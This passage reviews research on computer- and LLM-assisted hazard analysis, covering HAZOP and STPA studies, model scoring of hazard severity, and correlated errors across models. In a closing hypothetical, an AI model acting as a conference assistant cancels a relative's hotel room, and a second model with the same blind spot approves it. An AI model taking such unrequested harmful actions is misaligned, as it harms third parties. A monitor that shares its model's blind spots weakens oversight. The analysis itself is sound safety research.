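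In *Computer Aided Hazard Identification*, Wakeman, Chung and colleagues give the example of an open valve that feeds a tank. High pressure before the valve increases the flow through it and into the tank, which raises the level. Each of these influences is drawn as an arrow. For every deviation, the program follows the arrows backwards to find causes and forwards to find consequences, so it misses any that depend on an arrow nobody has drawn.

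Wakeman and colleagues ran AutoHAZID on the plant in Lawley's 1974 account of HAZOP. The program gave about ten causes for each consequence, compared with about two in Lawley's account. Many of the extra causes were repetitive. Where Lawley wrote that an isolation valve might be closed in error, the program listed every isolation valve on the line. Others were wrong, such as a blockage in a pipe carrying clean liquid that could not freeze. The researchers added filters to merge similar causes, drop repeats and reject faults that the fluid made impossible. They reasoned that if only one scenario in twenty was new and interesting, reading the report would probably take more effort than it saved.

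AutoHAZID became the core of a larger system called HAZID. McCoy and Chung (2001), in *Trial of the "HAZID" Tool for Computer-Based HAZOP Emulation*, report that HAZID found 33–60% of the scenarios in conventional HAZOPs on plants it had not been tuned on. Only about 10–30% of the scenarios HAZID generated were correct and useful. At 20%, a reader would have to read 250 entries to find 50 good ones.

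*Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) reviews more than 30 years of using such programs and finds that they significantly improved quality when combined with a manual study, but saved only a limited amount of work.

HAZID also needed a lot of information. For a trial on a gas-cleaning plant, it took in descriptions of 558 pipes, valves and other items from the owner's design database. It also needed data on how the items were connected, which valves were normally open, what the fluids contained, and what temperatures and pressures the equipment could withstand. It combined this with a library of models for each type of equipment.

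Nobody could draw an equivalent graph for the conference assistant. More flow into a tank always tends to raise the level, but a more insistent email to a hotel may produce a refund or a refusal. A language model doesn't need a graph because it works from a description in words, but nothing guarantees that it will trace every effect, as the program did by following every arrow.

### What recent experiments counted as correct

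Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, the same plant drawing and prompt. Each model produced worksheets without help. All four scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A scenario can be worded much like an expert's and still be wrong, since "the valve fails open" and "the valve fails closed" differ by only one word. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but at most about 13 of those could have been valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, which, unlike relief valves, depend on people following them.

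More elaborate prompting might help. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) took a model through the early stages of a HAZOP on a portable water-production unit, using several steps and worked examples. Experts on the unit reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness, but reviewers can notice a missing hazard only if they think of it themselves.

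In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) at York had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. ChatGPT was generally more comprehensive, but neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a serious fault in STPA, because nobody derives a constraint from a hazard that is missing from the stages after the first.

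The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* has a language model propose the controllers and their control actions. Ordinary code then creates a slot for each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, and the model must fill the slot or explain why that type does not apply. This prevents an analysis from leaving a whole column blank, as the study of the coding agent did. However, a controller that the model never proposes gets no slots. When five models analyzed the same three systems, their averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system.

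The researchers then applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included a report emailed while it still contained errors, and a system description that someone had altered to steer the analysis. From these they derived the eight principles for the tool's machinery. To test whether models could recover the principles, they had models analyse the tool and used a keyword search to see which principles the analyses touched on. Two strong models together covered all eight, and 18 of the 21 principles for the analysis itself. Two weaker models covered three of the eight and 12 of the 21.

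The prompt contained all 29 principles, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The prompt can't fully explain it, though, because the weaker pair covered six of the eight when the prompt contained none of them. No practising safety engineer has scored the analyses.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help apply STPA to an app that recommends walking trails. They listed 20 stakeholders and 145 losses. GPT-4o generated 1,159 hazards from these in a few minutes, for under $2, and the researchers used it to merge the hazards into 50.

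| Study | What counted as correct | Who or what judged | Were missed hazards measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and Chung | A scenario in a conventional HAZOP | Comparison with the HAZOP | Yes, but only those the HAZOP had found |
| Lee and colleagues | Similarity to an expert worksheet; valid scenarios | Comparison with the worksheet | Only indirectly, through similarity |
| Fulford and colleagues | Coverage, accuracy and usefulness | Experts on the system | Only those the experts could think of |
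| Kaya and colleagues | Comprehensive answers, correct format, systems thinking | The researchers' comparison of two models | The main findings concern reasoning, not a count of hazards |
| *Who Analyses the Analyser?* | Words associated with 29 principles | A keyword search | Only against the researchers' own principles |
| Hong and colleagues | Hazards that seemed worth considering | The researchers | No |

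### Whether models find what people missed

Comparing a language model's hazard list with an expert worksheet can't show whether the model found real hazards that the experts missed, because those hazards aren't on the worksheet. Hong and colleagues offer more direct evidence, saying that without the analysis they would not have anticipated many of the hazards, including that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions. This shows that the analysis helped three software researchers, but a mountain rescuer would probably have thought of the trail hazard immediately.

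Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of STPA using ChatGPT*, used ChatGPT to analyze hazards in automatic emergency braking and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT may outperform human experts if people design the collaboration carefully, but may be inadequate without human intervention. The models they used are now several generations old, so their finding about the need for human intervention may be more out of date than their finding that models can help.

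A better test would use accidents that a human study had failed to predict, like the fertiliser-plant fire that an STPA team anticipated. A model's training data may include the accident report, so the test would need an unpublished accident or one that happened after training ended. Liang and Sin already found too few industrial HAZOPs available for ordinary validation.

Until someone runs such a test, the accidents suggest where models should help most. At Moerdijk, a model given the data sheets for ethylbenzene and the altered catalyst could well have connected the warning in one with the change in the other. At Texas City, a model could have read every incident report before the HAZOP meeting. But a model would have had no more information about T2's unpublished second reaction than the owners did.

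### Finding the good rows

Hong and colleagues found that their analysis quickly became unmanageable. Some of the 50 merged hazards are not hazards in the sense used here, such as the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing feature. They chose three of the 50 to design controls for: poor personalisation, lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They did not choose dangerous trail conditions, the most serious hazard on the list. They were illustrating a method rather than protecting hikers, but their choice shows how easily the most serious hazard on a long list can go unaddressed.

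Human reviewers see the same mixture of useful and poor entries. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* reports that product-safety professionals thought ChatGPT generally did better at brainstorming tasks, such as suggesting how a product might fail, but found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites another study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT wrote.

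One remedy is to have a model rank the list so that people read the worst hazards first. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on a similar task, using 3,000 cases from car makers' safety studies. In each case the car produces drive force that nobody requested, while the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary. The model describes the resulting danger and rates it under ISO 26262, from "QM", which requires no special safety measures, through classes A, B and C.

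The models almost always identified who was at risk, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for agreement with the engineers' account of how the situation would lead to an accident. Their ratings were also poor. The best model scored 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of class A to C cases they wrongly rated as QM from 15% to 41%. Disagreement among the engineers can't explain much of these errors, since two independent reviewers had agreed on about 90% of the annotations.

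A company that let these models sort its hazards would therefore put many serious ones at the bottom. Newer models may rank hazards better, but SAFARI supplies the malfunction in every case, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can find a malfunction nobody has listed.

### Why repeated runs stop helping

Because a run costs so little, a developer could run a model twenty times and combine the lists. This adds more if the runs miss different hazards. Suppose each run finds 48% of the hazards on average. In the middle column below, every run misses the same fifth of the hazards and has a 60% chance of finding each of the others. In the right-hand column, every run has a 48% chance of finding each hazard, independently of the other runs.

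| Runs combined | Found, if a fifth are always missed | Found, if omissions are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 67% | 73% |
| 5 | 79% | 96% |
| 20 | 80% | Over 99.9% |

If every run misses the same 20% of hazards, the list stops growing at 80%. A developer who saw no new hazards in the last ten runs might wrongly conclude that the list was complete. An estimate based on the overlap between runs would support that conclusion, as it can with two human teams.

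*Who Analyses the Analyser?* has some direct evidence of this. Four models covered 9, 12, 15 and 17 of the 21 principles for the analysis, and together they covered only 17. If their omissions had been independent, the expected number of principles missed by all four would have been about 0.3, but the actual number was four. The comparison probably exaggerates the overlap, because some principles, such as consistent formatting, are unlikely to come up in any hazard analysis. Running the same model again also added little. One model covered the same number of principles in all three runs, and another's total varied by about one. But the researchers had set randomness to its minimum, so a developer who raised it would see more variety.

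Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge other models' answers, judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. The studies disagree about how much changing developer helps, perhaps because they used different tasks, but none supports treating two models as independent.

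These studies measured wrong answers rather than missing hazards, and omissions may be harder to catch. A checker can compare two models' answers and investigate conflicts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this fails when models share a consistent error, because there is no contradiction to detect. If both models omit a hazard, the checker has neither a contradiction nor a statement to investigate.

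People who check a model's hazard list can miss the same hazards the model missed. Siddique argues that reviewers who start from such a list spend most of their effort checking its entries, think within its categories, and doubt any hazard that only they have noticed. In his worked example, an engineer who would find 85% of the hazards alone finds only 68% when working with a model that finds 65%. He chose these effects for illustration and did not measure them, so the 68% is not evidence. He cites some support for the general idea from a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

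Siddique's remedy is for people to write their own list before they see the model's. For *k* people and one model working separately, he gives the share of hazards found as

1 − ρ*q*ₛ − (1 − ρ)(1 − *q*ₕ)^*k* (1 − *q*ₐ),

where *q*ₕ and *q*ₐ are the chances that a person and the model find a given hazard, and ρ*q*ₛ is the share that everyone misses together. With his values of 0.85 and 0.65 for the chances and 0.12 for the shared omissions, three people and a model find about 88%. Adding people shrinks only the last term, so a hundred of them would still find 88%. The formula is not entirely consistent, because one person with a model comes out at 84%, which is less than the 85% that person finds alone. But the ceiling it describes is real for any group with a common blind spot.

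Shared omissions are most likely when an agent writes the hazard list for its own task. The conference assistant could write one in seconds for every request, which would solve the problem that the user states the intent only after any study is over. But if it does not recognise that cancelling a relative's hotel room is harmful, it will probably leave the cancellation off the list and then cancel the room. A second model with the same blind spot would approve both the list and the cancellation, and nobody would have asked the relative, who would object at once.
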